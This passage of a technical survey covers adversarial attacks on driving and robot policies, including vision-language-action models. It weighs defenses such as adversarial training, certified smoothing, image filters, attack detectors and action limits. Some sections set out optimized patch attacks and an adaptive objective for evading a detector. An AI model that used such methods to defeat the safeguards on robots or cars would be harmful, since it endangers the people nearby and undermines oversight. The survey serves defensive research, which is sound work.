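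They ran five older attacks in the same way, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of test directly. The recorded-frame results are for daytime scenes:

| Attack on SimLingo | Success on recorded frames | Route completed | Off road | Routes with the car stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps | 95.5% | 23.1% | 16.3% | 70% |
| Adversarial flow matching | 87.1% | 17.3% | 40.1% | 60% |
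| Single gradient step | 79.5% | 42.3% | 15.0% | 70% |
| Small color changes | 71.4% | 10.6% | 26.1% | 50% |
| Diffusion-based | 60.0% | 5.1% | 18.6% | 70% |
| Recoloring | 32.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The attacks rank in almost the opposite order in the simulator as they do on recorded frames. The recoloring attack appeared weak on recorded frames, but in the simulator it stopped the car at the start of every route. It probably appeared weak because a plan to stay still neither leaves the lane nor hits anything, so the recorded-frame measure doesn't count it as a failure. The attack that uses repeated gradient steps scored highest on recorded frames, but in the simulator the car traveled farther under it than under four of the other attacks.

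Route completion has the opposite flaw, since a car that never starts scores worse than one that drives off the road. Zeng and colleagues note this, and their attack was clearly the most dangerous on the off-road measure. Their altered images also stayed closest to the originals, with an SSIM of 0.96, compared with 0.51 for the single gradient step. But the closed-loop test had no random-noise control and used only ten routes.

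The attack couldn't run live in this form, because each image took about 6.7 seconds on a high-end graphics card. The team suggests that an attacker could insert an occasional prepared frame or print the pattern on a roadside object, but they didn't test either in a moving car.

The attacks transferred between models less well than the paper suggests by calling their transfer robust. Images made for SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser only 12.8% of the time. Images made for TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo 46.7% of the time, but the rates for all six attacks were between 45% and 51%. The recoloring attack even succeeded against SimLingo more often with images made for TransFuser than with images made for SimLingo. This suggests that many of SimLingo's failures on the transferred images had a cause other than the attacks, perhaps that the images were unlike those in its training data.

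The experiments don't show whether other software reduced the effect of the network's errors. The team reports SimLingo's predicted paths and the car's behavior, but not the steering commands in between, the stage at which the GPS rule acted in TCP.

### Lidar and position signals

There is little evidence about attacks on sensors other than cameras. Of the nine open-source Leaderboard agents that Wong and colleagues list, three use lidar and seven use GPS positions along the route, but none of the experiments above altered either signal. Earlier researchers built objects that lidar-based detectors miss, but a missed detection, like a wrong steering angle on a recorded frame, doesn't show what a complete cloned policy would do.

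The camera attacks provide indirect evidence about lidar. TransFuser's lidar kept working throughout the blur test, and the car still crashed repeatedly. Working lidar isn't enough to prevent crashes if the policy relies on the camera for information that lidar doesn't provide, such as the color of a traffic light, or if it combines the two in a way that lets a bad image spoil the result. Nobody has run the reverse test on these agents, with clean images and false lidar points.

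Position signals may be the more serious weakness, because the rule that protected TCP assumes they are correct. An attacker who could shift the GPS reading might make the rule reject a correct prediction and steer toward the wrong place, without having to fool the network. This is an inference from how the rule works, not an experimental result, and how far it applies depends on the vehicle. Comma.ai, for instance, has removed GPS from the part of openpilot that estimates the car's motion, after finding that erratic readings could occasionally make the estimate worse.

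## Training cloned policies to withstand perturbations

Developers can train a cloned policy on perturbed images so that it learns to act as it would on clean ones. With small policies, this training has often reduced ordinary performance more than it improved robustness. Retraining only the image encoder of a large VLA has worked better, recovering many of the successes lost to patches with little loss of performance on clean images. But it protects much less well against patches optimized for the retrained model, and one other kind of patch still defeats it almost completely.

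### The minimax objective

Ordinary cloning minimizes the average loss on the recorded images. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),\,a\big)\Big]$$

At each training step, the developer attacks the current policy to find a harmful δ for each image, then adjusts the weights so that the action on the perturbed image moves closer to the demonstrator's. The adjusted policy has new weaknesses, so the next step starts with a new attack. Training with attacks of ten gradient steps each takes roughly eleven times the usual computation, so developers often use a weaker attack. Even a strong attack may miss the worst perturbation, so this training doesn't guarantee a robust policy.

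TRADES, a variant from research on image classifiers, separates accuracy from stability. For a policy with continuous actions, the objective is roughly

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(o),a\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\pi_\theta(o+\delta)-\pi_\theta(o)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The loss on the clean image keeps the policy's actions close to the demonstrator's. The penalty, weighted by β, reduces how much the policy's action changes when the image changes slightly. A very large β favors a policy that outputs the same action for every image, which is useless even though perturbations don't affect it.

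Both objectives assume that the right action stays the same under the perturbation. The minimax version uses the demonstrator's recorded action as the target for the perturbed image. TRADES uses the policy's own action on the clean image as that target, so it can also make the policy's mistakes more stable. The assumption is reasonable for small perturbations, which rarely mislead people.

A cloned policy cannot withstand every perturbation within the budget ε if the budget is large enough to hide a detail that matters. Suppose two recorded images differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, but the demonstrator moved by *a*₁ in one and *a*₂ in the other. The image halfway between them is within the budget of both. The policy can output only one action for that image, so its error for at least one of the recordings is at least half the distance between *a*₁ and *a*₂. With a budget of 8 levels, this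 affects details that differ from their background by 16 levels or less, such as a pale thread on pale tissue. Most objects stand out much more than that, so this conflict probably explains only a small part of the loss of performance that experimenters have measured.

### What it cost a surgical robot

Jin and colleagues tried TRADES on the ACT policy that picked up foam with the da Vinci robot. During training, they alternated between the disruptive versions of their three attacks. They tried β values of 1, 3 and 6, and kept 1 because larger values hurt clean performance even more. These are the success rates, with ten trials per condition:

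| Attack | Ordinary training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Universal | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Per-frame | 0 | 0.2 |
| Photometric | 0 | 0 |

Without an attack, the policy trained to withstand perturbations succeeded a third as often as the ordinary policy, mostly because its grasps were imprecise. The universal perturbation no longer affected it, but the ordinary policy still did better under that attack. Its only gain was two more successes under the per-frame attack, which could easily be chance.

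Even at face value, the defense lowers the overall success rate unless attacks are very common. If the per-frame attack occurs in a share *q* of operations, the ordinary policy succeeds in 0.9(1 − *q*) of all operations and the TRADES policy in 0.3(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*. The two rates are equal at *q* = 0.75, so the TRADES policy succeeds more often only if attacks occur in more than three-quarters of operations.

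The photometric attack still defeated the policy completely, although the training had included it. Jin and colleagues think this is because the attack produces a new change for every image. Its lack of a strict pixel limit may matter more, since the per-frame attack also produces a new change for every image and the policy had a little success against it.

This was one policy on one task, so it doesn't establish what the method would cost a larger policy.

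### Following a person and driving a car

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) measured how much adversarial training worsened the performance of a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognized the hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. Another turned 541 lidar distances into one of seven movements.

They trained the gesture network with perturbation budgets of zero (ordinary training), one and two brightness levels, then tested the robot in seven scenarios without any attack. The network misclassified two gestures with ordinary training, two with a budget of one level and 18 with a budget of two. A budget of one level therefore did not increase the robot's errors in these tests, but accuracy on held-out images fell from 98.4% to 92.8%, and to 71.9% with a budget of two.

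The paper's title states a strong conclusion, but the team tested a fairly weak version of the training, adjusting only the last few layers of the network. With a perturbation budget of two levels, the network correctly classified only 32.5% of its own training images under attack, about the same as guessing among three gestures. The training thus reduced the network's performance without making it much more robust.

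For the lidar network, the team wanted a guarantee that the robot would never drive forward with an obstacle less than 20 centimeters ahead. They computed bounds on the network's output over sets of possible lidar readings and trained the network until the bounds met this requirement. An ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, but an attack could make it choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimeters in front of it. Networks trained with three increasingly strict versions of the guarantee completed five, four and none of the scenarios. With the two milder versions, all the failures happened while the robot was moving forward, so the training had apparently made it too reluctant to move forward.

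In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models to test whether newer methods had changed this tradeoff. In one experiment, they trained driving policies on a person's drives around a test track and ran them in a closed-loop simulator. In summer and winter conditions like those in the training data, most models trained without adversarial perturbations completed all 200 runs without leaving the road. None of the models trained with large perturbation budgets could drive safely, although a larger convolutional network and a vision transformer performed best. The simulated drives included no attacks, so they show how adversarial training affected ordinary driving but not whether it made the policies more robust.

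The gesture experiment measured both. The team tested accuracy on newly collected images and, separately, accuracy on held-out images under an attack with a budget of 8 levels:

| Network and training | New images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial (budget 4) | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| Small vision transformer, ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
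| Large vision transformer, adversarial (budget 8) | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The last network also used adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights as well as the images during training. Compared with the best ordinary network, it lost about 5 points of accuracy on new images and gained 89 points under attack. Lechner and colleagues still conclude that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness. That conclusion fits most of their models but is hard to reconcile with this one. However, its robustness was measured with only one type of gradient attack, and a stronger attack might lower the figure.

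Model size may matter because, according to one proof, a model can fit *n* training examples with about *n* parameters but needs about *nd* to fit them smoothly, where *d* is the number of values in each input. For 20,000 frames of 84 by 84 color video, *nd* is about 420 million. The true requirement is probably lower because images from one camera are so similar. Even so, the convolutional networks in the driving experiment had only 0.4 to 7.7 million parameters.

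### Retraining a VLA's image encoder

Xu and colleagues paired their EDPA patch attack with a defense that retrains only OpenVLA's image encoder. If *E*₀ is the original encoder and *E* the new one, the objective is

$$\min_{E}\;\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\alpha\,\|E(o)-E_0(o)\|^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|E(o\oplus\delta)-E_0(o)\|^2\Big]$$

where *o* ⊕ δ is the image with a patch in it and α is 0.5. As in TRADES, one part preserves behavior on clean images and the other discourages change. But the objective compares the encoder's features instead of the policy's actions, so it needs no demonstrated actions, and the rest of the model stays as it was.

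During training, the team keeps optimizing the patch against the changing encoder. Every 1,000 steps they restart the patch from a random pattern, so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one patch. They acknowledge that a patch may sometimes cover an important object. In that case, the encoder has to learn to reproduce features of something the image no longer shows.

These are failure rates averaged over the four groups of simulated LIBERO tasks. Two of the patches come from Wang and colleagues' earlier objectives, which played no part in the training:

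| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| Pushes the arm off its direction of travel | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| Pushes toward the farthest permitted action | 97.4% | 78.3% |

The loss is only 1.5 percentage points, far less than in the surgical trial. The retrained encoder almost eliminates the harm from a random patch and also helps against patches made by methods not used in its training. But optimized patches still make most runs fail, and the EDPA patch makes 91.2% of runs fail on the long tasks.

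Several differences could explain the smaller drop in performance. OpenVLA's encoder is much larger than the surgical policy and had already been extensively pretrained. The patch also covers only about 5% of the image, so the encoder can extract most of the necessary information from the rest. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

### Transferring robustness between tasks

Retraining an encoder for every new task is expensive. Zhang and colleagues found that a developer can do it for a few tasks and add the resulting change in weights to a policy for another task. For each source task *i*, they subtract the original encoder's weights from the retrained ones:

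$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{robust}}-\theta_i,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}\;\leftarrow\;\theta_{\text{new}}+r\,\frac{\bar\Delta}{\|\bar\Delta\|}$$

Here Δ̄ is the average of the changes and *r* is their average length. The rescaling matters because changes learned on different tasks point in very different directions, so averaging them shortens the result. The two changes in the main experiment had an average length of 10.6 and a cosine of only 0.09, and their average had a length of 7.8. Restoring the length multiplies the average by 1.35. But doubling the average lowered the success rate on long tasks without an attack from 90.4% to 76.8%.

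The method requires that all the encoders share an architecture and starting weights. It doesn't retrain the new policy at all.

The team also ran an adaptive attack, which Xu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include. They spent 50,000 optimization steps making new patches for each defended policy, as many as they had used for the original. These are success rates for OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, with patches in both cameras' images:

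| Tasks and encoder | No patch | Original patches | New patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal tasks, undefended | 97.2% | 22.2% | – |
| Goal tasks, retrained on them | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Goal tasks, transferred | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Long tasks, undefended | 93.2% | 10.0% | – |
| Long tasks, retrained on them | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Long tasks, transferred | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

With the original patches, both defenses seem to solve most of the problem. The new patches remove about half the gain on long tasks. The defended policies still do much better than the undefended one, so the protection is partly real, but it looks much stronger than it is when tested with fixed patches.

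Even this adaptive attack may not be the strongest. It uses the EDPA objective, which disturbs the encoder's features, and the defense trains the encoder to keep those features stable. Against Xu and colleagues' retrained encoder, the patch that pushed the policy toward the farthest action did more harm than EDPA. An attacker with all the weights could optimize the farthest-action objective against the defended policy instead.

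A defense that works against one patch attack can also fail almost completely against another. On goal tasks, OpenVLA trained with Xu and colleagues' method had a 60.4% success rate under EDPA but only 2.8% under AGSD, a patch attack that targets the model's attention. With another training method, SARF, the success rate was 74.6% under EDPA and 73.0% under AGSD. The transferred defenses had almost the same strengths and weaknesses as the training they came from.

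Zhang and colleagues then tested the method on a real arm controlled by π0, using printed patches and running 100 trials for each of four tasks. The undefended policies succeeded in 68.0% of trials on average without patches and 20.3% with them. The transferred defense raised the success rate with patches to 45.8%, which recovered about half of the loss and was close to the 48.5% from retraining on each task.

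This is the best physical evidence so far that training can help, but it has three gaps. The team re-optimized patches against the defended policies only in simulation. They give no success rate for the defended arm without a patch, so we don't know whether the defense lowers normal performance on the real robot. In simulation, the transferred defense lowered π0's clean success on long tasks from 81.0% to 75.8%. They also didn't test an unoptimized print on the real robot. Retraining removed nearly all the harm from random patches in simulation, so some of the recovery might come from tolerating any unfamiliar card on the table.

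### Guarantees from random noise

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget, even one found by a stronger future attack, can do more than a stated amount of harm. Randomized smoothing is the most practical way to get one for a large network. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the input and measures the system's average behavior. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly, so it can't change the average behavior much, whatever the network has learned.

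Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied this to reinforcement learners that choose among a few actions, such as moving a paddle up or down. These agents compute a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the total reward that would follow. CROP averages the Q-values over noisy copies of the observation and calculates a certified radius, within which no perturbation can change the chosen action:

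$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the normal curve. The radius grows with σ and with the gap between *q*₁ and *q*₂, but more noise also tends to narrow that gap.

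A guarantee for each action is too strict for a long task, because a single uncertified step can invalidate the guarantee for the whole run. In Pong, it hardly matters what the paddle does while the ball is moving away. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certified the total reward and let individual actions change. If the noisy agent wins with probability *p* when nobody attacks it, then under attack

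$$P(\text{win})\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

where *B* limits the total size of the perturbation over the whole game. To get *B*, square every change to every pixel in every frame, add up the squares and take the square root. The attacker may watch the game and save the budget for critical moments. The proof shows that, even so, the worst possible case is no worse than spending the entire budget on one pixel of the first frame.

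In a one-point version of Pong and in a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed performance of the noisy agents was better than the actual performance of undefended agents under attack. But the guarantees weakened in longer games, because the attacker's total budget grows with the number of frames. In one of the formulas from CROP, which also certifies total reward, an attacker who can change each of *H* frames by ε has a total budget of ε√*H*.

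Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, later obtained tighter bounds on average reward and extended them to other ways of measuring the perturbation.

### What would carry over to cloning

Policy smoothing would apply to cloned policies almost unchanged. The proof treats the policy as a black box, allows continuous actions and requires only a yes-or-no outcome for each run, such as whether the robot finished the task. The developer would need to run the noisy policy many times to estimate *p*, but wouldn't need a reward for training. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs. That many runs of a 20-second robot task would take about 56 hours of motion, so a simulator would be more practical.

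CROP's guarantee for single actions is harder to adapt because a cloned policy has no Q-values to average. A developer could instead average the probabilities OpenVLA assigns to its 256 action bins. But neighboring bins represent almost the same movement, so a proof that the bin never changes would be much stricter than a robot needs.

The bigger problem is the size of the guarantee. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of runs with noise of σ = 0.1, about 25 of 255 brightness levels. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the formula guarantees at least 50% success as long as

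$$B\le 0.1\times 1.28=0.128$$

Within this certified radius, an attacker can change about 1,070 pixel values by one brightness level each, out of about 8.5 million in a 400-step task with one 84 by 84 color camera.

The main experiments by Kalra and colleagues let every value change by up to 16/256, which allows a perturbation of size 9.1 in a single frame, about 70 times the certified radius. To certify 50% success against even one such frame, σ would have to be about 7, seven times the full range from black to white. No policy could get anything useful from an image with that much noise. For camera images, the theorem therefore covers only perturbations much smaller than those in the attack experiments, and it can't be improved without further assumptions about the task.

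### Changes outside the pixel budget

A pixel budget also poorly describes many changes a robot will meet. If a lamp brightens a whole frame by 10 levels, a person will hardly notice, but the change has a size of 5.7, well outside the certified radius in the example. The change also exceeds a training budget of 8 levels per pixel. A patch that covers 5% of the frame and shifts each value there by half the brightness range produces a change of size about 16.

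Robustness to small pixel changes within a budget doesn't necessarily extend to changes in season or lighting. In the driving experiment, Lechner and colleagues also tested the models in autumn and at night, conditions missing from the training data. Adversarial training made every model perform worse in these conditions, especially in autumn.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many defenses for reinforcement learners look strong because attacks limited to small pixel changes can hardly alter what an image depicts. They used a diffusion model to generate realistic images that fit the preceding frames but show a different situation from the real one. These images defeated even the most sophisticated defenses in their tests.

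Training on such images with the original action as the label would make little sense. If an image convincingly shows the cup on the left when it is really on the right, a human operator would reach left too. The policy can't recover the correct action from the image and would need another source of information, such as a second camera.

A certificate against patches can limit the area changed instead of how much each pixel changes, which suits printed patches much better. *CertVLA* (2026) proposes one for VLAs with continuous actions. The method makes masked copies of the image, arranged so that at least one hides the whole patch. Any action sequence it certifies is guaranteed to be close to the model's prediction from a partly covered image without the attack, but that prediction may itself be wrong. The guarantee also assumes a limit on the patch's size.

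## Filters, detectors and limits on action at run time

Developers can also protect a robot while it runs, without changing the policy's weights. They can clean each camera image before the policy receives it, try to detect an attack, or restrict the robot's actions whatever the policy outputs. All three approaches have prevented failures in many runs when the attack wasn't designed to get past the defense. But only one of the defenses below has been tested against an attack optimized to defeat it, and a limit on action can't rule out movements that are normal in one scene and harmful in another.

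### Compressing the image

Besides adversarial training, Jin and colleagues tried JPEG compression as a defense for the ACT policy that picked up foam with the surgical robot. With compression, the success rate over ten trials per condition rose from 0.6 to 0.8 under the universal perturbation and from 0 to 0.3 under the per-frame perturbation. It stayed at 0 under the photometric attack, which resembles a change in lighting.

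The difference probably comes from what JPEG discards. The method divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of patterns, from a uniform average to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength *c* of each pattern to a multiple of a step *q*:

$$c\;\leftarrow\;q\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, which people notice less. At the team's quality setting of 75, the standard brightness steps are 8 for the average and 50 for the finest pattern. Raising and lowering alternate pixels by 3 levels in a plain gray block changes the strength of the finest pattern by about 20, which rounds to zero, so the perturbation disappears. Brightening the whole block by 10 levels changes the strength of the average by 80, which is exactly ten steps, so the change survives.

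With so few trials, gains of two and three successes could be chance. The team doesn't report how the policy did with compressed images and no attack. They also don't describe an attack computed with the compression in place, although an attacker could optimize over compression along with other transformations.

Compression gives little protection against patches. When Han and colleagues compressed images at a quality setting of 10, which visibly degrades a picture, their patches still succeeded 90% of the time against OpenVLA and 100% against π0-FAST. Adding noise or reducing the number of brightness levels left the attack success rate at 98% or more. Wang and colleagues, who made patches from the start of a run, also found that milder compression and blurring gave little protection. A patch can contain large areas of strong color, which survive the rounding in compression for the same reason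 that a brighter block does.

### Finding the patch and painting over it

A more selective filter is designed to locate the patch and cover only that. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) does this using the VLA's attention, which is the weight the model gives to each part of the image. A patch tends to attract attention, but so do the gripper and the object it has to pick up. The method therefore uses the joint positions and the camera's calibration to work out where the arm should appear, and discounts the attention there.

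It then tries nine edits on each remaining suspicious region, including gray fill, blur and inpainting, which fills a region from its surroundings. An edit qualifies if it draws the model's attention away from the region and if a different kind of edit produces a similar pattern of attention over the rest of the scene. The method favors qualifying edits that most reduce attention to the region and make the predicted action more certain. It normally keeps the chosen edit for 20 control steps before searching again.

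These are OpenVLA's success rates in simulation, from 80 runs without a patch and 240 with each patch:

| Patch | No defense | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Plain gray | 67.9% | 59.2% |
| Optimized patch with its pixels shuffled | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Pushes toward the farthest permitted action | 0% | 52.9% |
| EDPA | 3.3% | 53.8% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 54.6% |
| Pushes the arm off its direction of travel | 8.8% | 38.3% |

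The shuffled patch has the same colors as the optimized one but does no harm to an undefended policy, so the damage comes from the pattern. RECLAIM recovers about three-quarters of the successes lost to three of the four optimized patches and about half of those lost to the fourth. The selection process matters a great deal, since the success rate under the farthest-action patch was only 7.1% when the team simply filled every suspicious region with gray.

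RECLAIM hurts performance mainly on long tasks. With a harmless gray patch in view, it lowered success on them from 53.3% to 28.3%. It has more chances during a long task to cover something the robot needs to see.

The defense provided almost no benefit for NORA, another VLA, raising its success rate under the farthest-action patch from 37.1% to 40.1%. A gain of three points could easily be chance, though Zhu and colleagues take it as support for the method's ability to protect different models.

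Timing would also be a problem on a real robot. The delay averages 0.55 seconds per step, but each full search causes a pause of nearly six seconds. That pause is harmless in a simulator, but a robot holding a moving or slippery object may not be able to wait that long. The team tested RECLAIM only in simulation and doesn't report an attack designed to defeat it.

### Recognizing an attack

A detector only has to raise an alarm, not repair the image. Sahu and colleagues, who attacked TransFuser and InterFuser, also built a detector called AD², a small network that receives images from three overlapping cameras at two consecutive moments. An attack may make the views disagree or change too abruptly between the two moments. The network labels each sample as clean, blurred, containing ghost objects or showing electromagnetic interference.

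AD² made no errors on 4,450 samples from a route it hadn't trained on, and each decision took 0.16 milliseconds. But its training data contained the same three attacks as the test, in the same simulator. General anomaly detectors, which hadn't learned what the attacks look like, could reliably separate only the blurred images from clean ones. AD² might therefore miss a new kind of attack.

The detector raised no false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds. The researchers suggest that an alarm could hand control to a backup system that parks the car, but they didn't build or test one.

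The main limit, which Sahu and colleagues state themselves, is their assumption that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They argue that evading it would take very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce amid background noise. This argument is reasonable for the blur and the interference, but the ghost objects are digital changes to the image. An attacker who can make those changes could also optimize them to evade the detector.

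### Adaptive tests

In an adaptive test, the experimenters give the attacker full knowledge of the defense and optimize a new attack against the whole system. Against a detector, the attacker has to harm the policy and also avoid an alarm. If *D* is the detector's suspicion score, one way to write this is

$$\max_\delta\;\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),a\big)-\lambda\,D(o+\delta)$$

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. The experimenters repeat the attack with different values of λ. If some value gives a perturbation that both ruins the task and escapes notice, the defense has failed.

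Of the defenses in this section, only one has passed such a test, and the test was narrow. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, noticed that patches which work across many tasks tend to corrupt the model's picture of the robot itself. Some create what looks to the encoder like a second arm, while others suppress the real one. A patch can't change the joint sensors, so the defense compares where those sensors place the arm with where the encoder's features suggest it is:

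$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,\min_{j\in\text{arm}}\|p_k-p_j\|^2}$$

The image is divided into small squares at positions *p*. The weight π_k is the share of "robot-like" evidence in square *k*, and the minimum is the distance to the nearest square that should contain the arm. If 20% of the evidence lies ten squares from where the arm should be and the rest is in the right place, *D* is √(0.2 × 100), or about 4.5 squares. When *D* is too high, the defense makes the encoder ignore the squares that contribute most to it.

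In simulation, the farthest-action patch made OpenVLA fail every run. With the defense, the success rate rose to 45% to 75% across the four groups of tasks, close to the undefended model's 53% to 78% without a patch. When a real arm had to put a toy duck in a bowl, the policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a printed patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defense.

For the adaptive tests, the team modified the farthest-action attack in two ways. One version was designed to preserve the encoder's features for the robot, and the other included *D* in its objective, as in the formula above. The second version still harmed the policy when λ was small, but the detector caught it. Increasing λ made the attack harder to detect but reduced its damage to little more than that of random noise. This tradeoff is encouraging, but both tests used one attack objective, one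 model and one group of simulated tasks.

The team acknowledges that the defense would miss an attack that changes how the policy perceives an object but not how it perceives the arm, because such an attack would produce no mismatch. The attack that made a robot pick up a watch instead of a toy bee might be of this kind, though nobody has tested the defense against it.

A certified defense such as *CertVLA* doesn't need an adaptive test for attacks within its assumptions, but it has to run the VLA many times for each decision.

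### When the alarm comes too late

Detecting an attack is not enough to restore a policy's performance. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of π0.5 to recognize an intermittent patch during simulated long tasks. When the patch appeared ten times per run, the classifier caught 85% of the attacked steps and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean ones. After each alarm, the defense weakened an internal feature associated with the patch. Task success rose only from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% without a patch. When the defense was given the patch's exact timing, success was 29.2%, so better detection wouldn't have helped much.

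Part of the difficulty may be that the robot is already in a bad position. *Beyond Patch Removal* (September 2026) measured this effect by removing an EDPA patch partway through a simulated run and letting OpenVLA-OFT continue with clean images. Counting started when the patch first had a sustained effect on the policy's actions. The policy plans in 0.4-second chunks of eight actions.

A drop in success after removal could have simpler causes than the optimized pattern. The researchers therefore repeated the runs with a random patch, and with artificial errors added to the robot's actions. The errors matched those caused by the attack in size, but pointed either in a new random direction each time or in one fixed direction throughout. The table gives the share of long tasks that the robot still completed, counting only runs that would have succeeded without interference:

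| Interference ended after | EDPA patch | Fixed-direction errors | Changing errors | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 1 more chunk | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 more chunks | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 more chunks | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

Removing the optimized patch two seconds after onset saved barely a third of the runs, while the policy recovered from equally large artificial errors in nearly nine cases out of ten. The attack evidently drives the robot into positions that are unusually hard for this policy to recover from, but the researchers don't know why. No objects left the workspace, and the failed runs ran out of time. But on these tasks the attacked arm spent an average of 8.9 steps touching things, compared with 3.9 under the random patch.

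The same researchers also trained an add-on to help the policy act correctly with the patch still in view. Switching it on one chunk after onset rescued 47.4% of long tasks, but waiting for five chunks reduced this to 20.5%. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning did about as well as the add-on at each delay, so timing mattered more than the choice of training. These results cover one type of patch in simulation.

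Even a perfect detector would therefore not prevent most of the long tasks in this experiment from failing if it took two seconds. Human supervision is unlikely to be faster, since the students who watched the surgical robot took 1.8 to 6.3 seconds to notice a problem. RECLAIM has a related weakness, because an attacker who reveals a patch just after a full search could have 19 steps before the next search, about half the longest exposure in the table.

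### Limits on a car

A planner can also be more cautious when the network is uncertain. Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, added this to the older openpilot software, which detected lane lines. They noticed that the network's confidence dropped sharply as the car approached a dirty-road patch. When it falls below a threshold, their system estimates how uncertain each point on a lane line is:

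$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2=\sigma_{\text{data}}^2+\sigma_{\text{model}}^2$$

The network outputs the first term, which represents noise in the image. To get the second term, the system runs the network 20 times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. It then moves both lane lines inward by σ_total, plans a path in the narrower space and slows the car. It also uses the most confident lane prediction from the last seven frames instead of the newest.

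In a closed-loop simulator, the patches pushed the vehicle running the original software 0.8 to 1.2 meters sideways, enough to leave the lane. With the modified system, the vehicle drifted 0.1 to 0.4 meters and stayed in its lane. The modification reduced the deviation by 55% to 91% across the patch settings.

Jiao and colleagues took the attack from earlier work and didn't adapt it to their defense. The defense relies on a drop in the network's confidence, so a patch that shifted the lane lines while keeping confidence high might never trigger the cautious mode. The memory of past frames also covers only 0.35 seconds, or 7 meters at the test speed, and one of their patches was 96 meters long. An attacker might even lower the network's confidence just to make cars brake.

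In the 2025 openpilot simulations by Chen and colleagues, the safety measures came from outside the network. The experimenters falsified the network's estimate of the distance to the car ahead, the curvature of the planned path, or both. Without any safety measures, every attacked run ended in an accident. They then added automatic emergency braking, a simulated driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds, and a check that blocks commands outside a fixed range, such as acceleration above 2 m/s² or braking harder than 3.5 m/s². These are the shares of accidents prevented, with 120 runs for each type of attack:

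| Safety measures | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and range check | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Emergency braking using the attacked data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| All three, braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

Emergency braking with an independent sensor prevented every accident caused by false distances. When the same brakes relied on the attacked data, they prevented less than a fifth of these accidents.

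Steering attacks were much harder to stop, and nearly half still caused an accident with all three measures active. Some accidents were avoided only because there was a vehicle ahead. The brakes can't detect a lane departure, but the car often sped toward that vehicle and triggered them before it left the lane. Drivers who reacted faster prevented more accidents. With a reaction time of one second, the driver alone prevented 77.5% of accidents from false curvature, compared with 40.0% at 3.5 seconds.

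When both estimates were false, the driver alone did better than all three measures together. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the emergency brakes, which take priority over the driver. The brakes can't be the whole explanation, because the rate had already fallen from 69.2% to 38.3% when only the range check was added, a drop Chen and colleagues don't explain.

The same study also tested a learned backup controller that received uncorrupted sensor data. When the main controller received false distances, the backup prevented nearly all collisions with the car ahead, but in 65.8% of runs the controlled car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it.

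### Harmful actions within the limits

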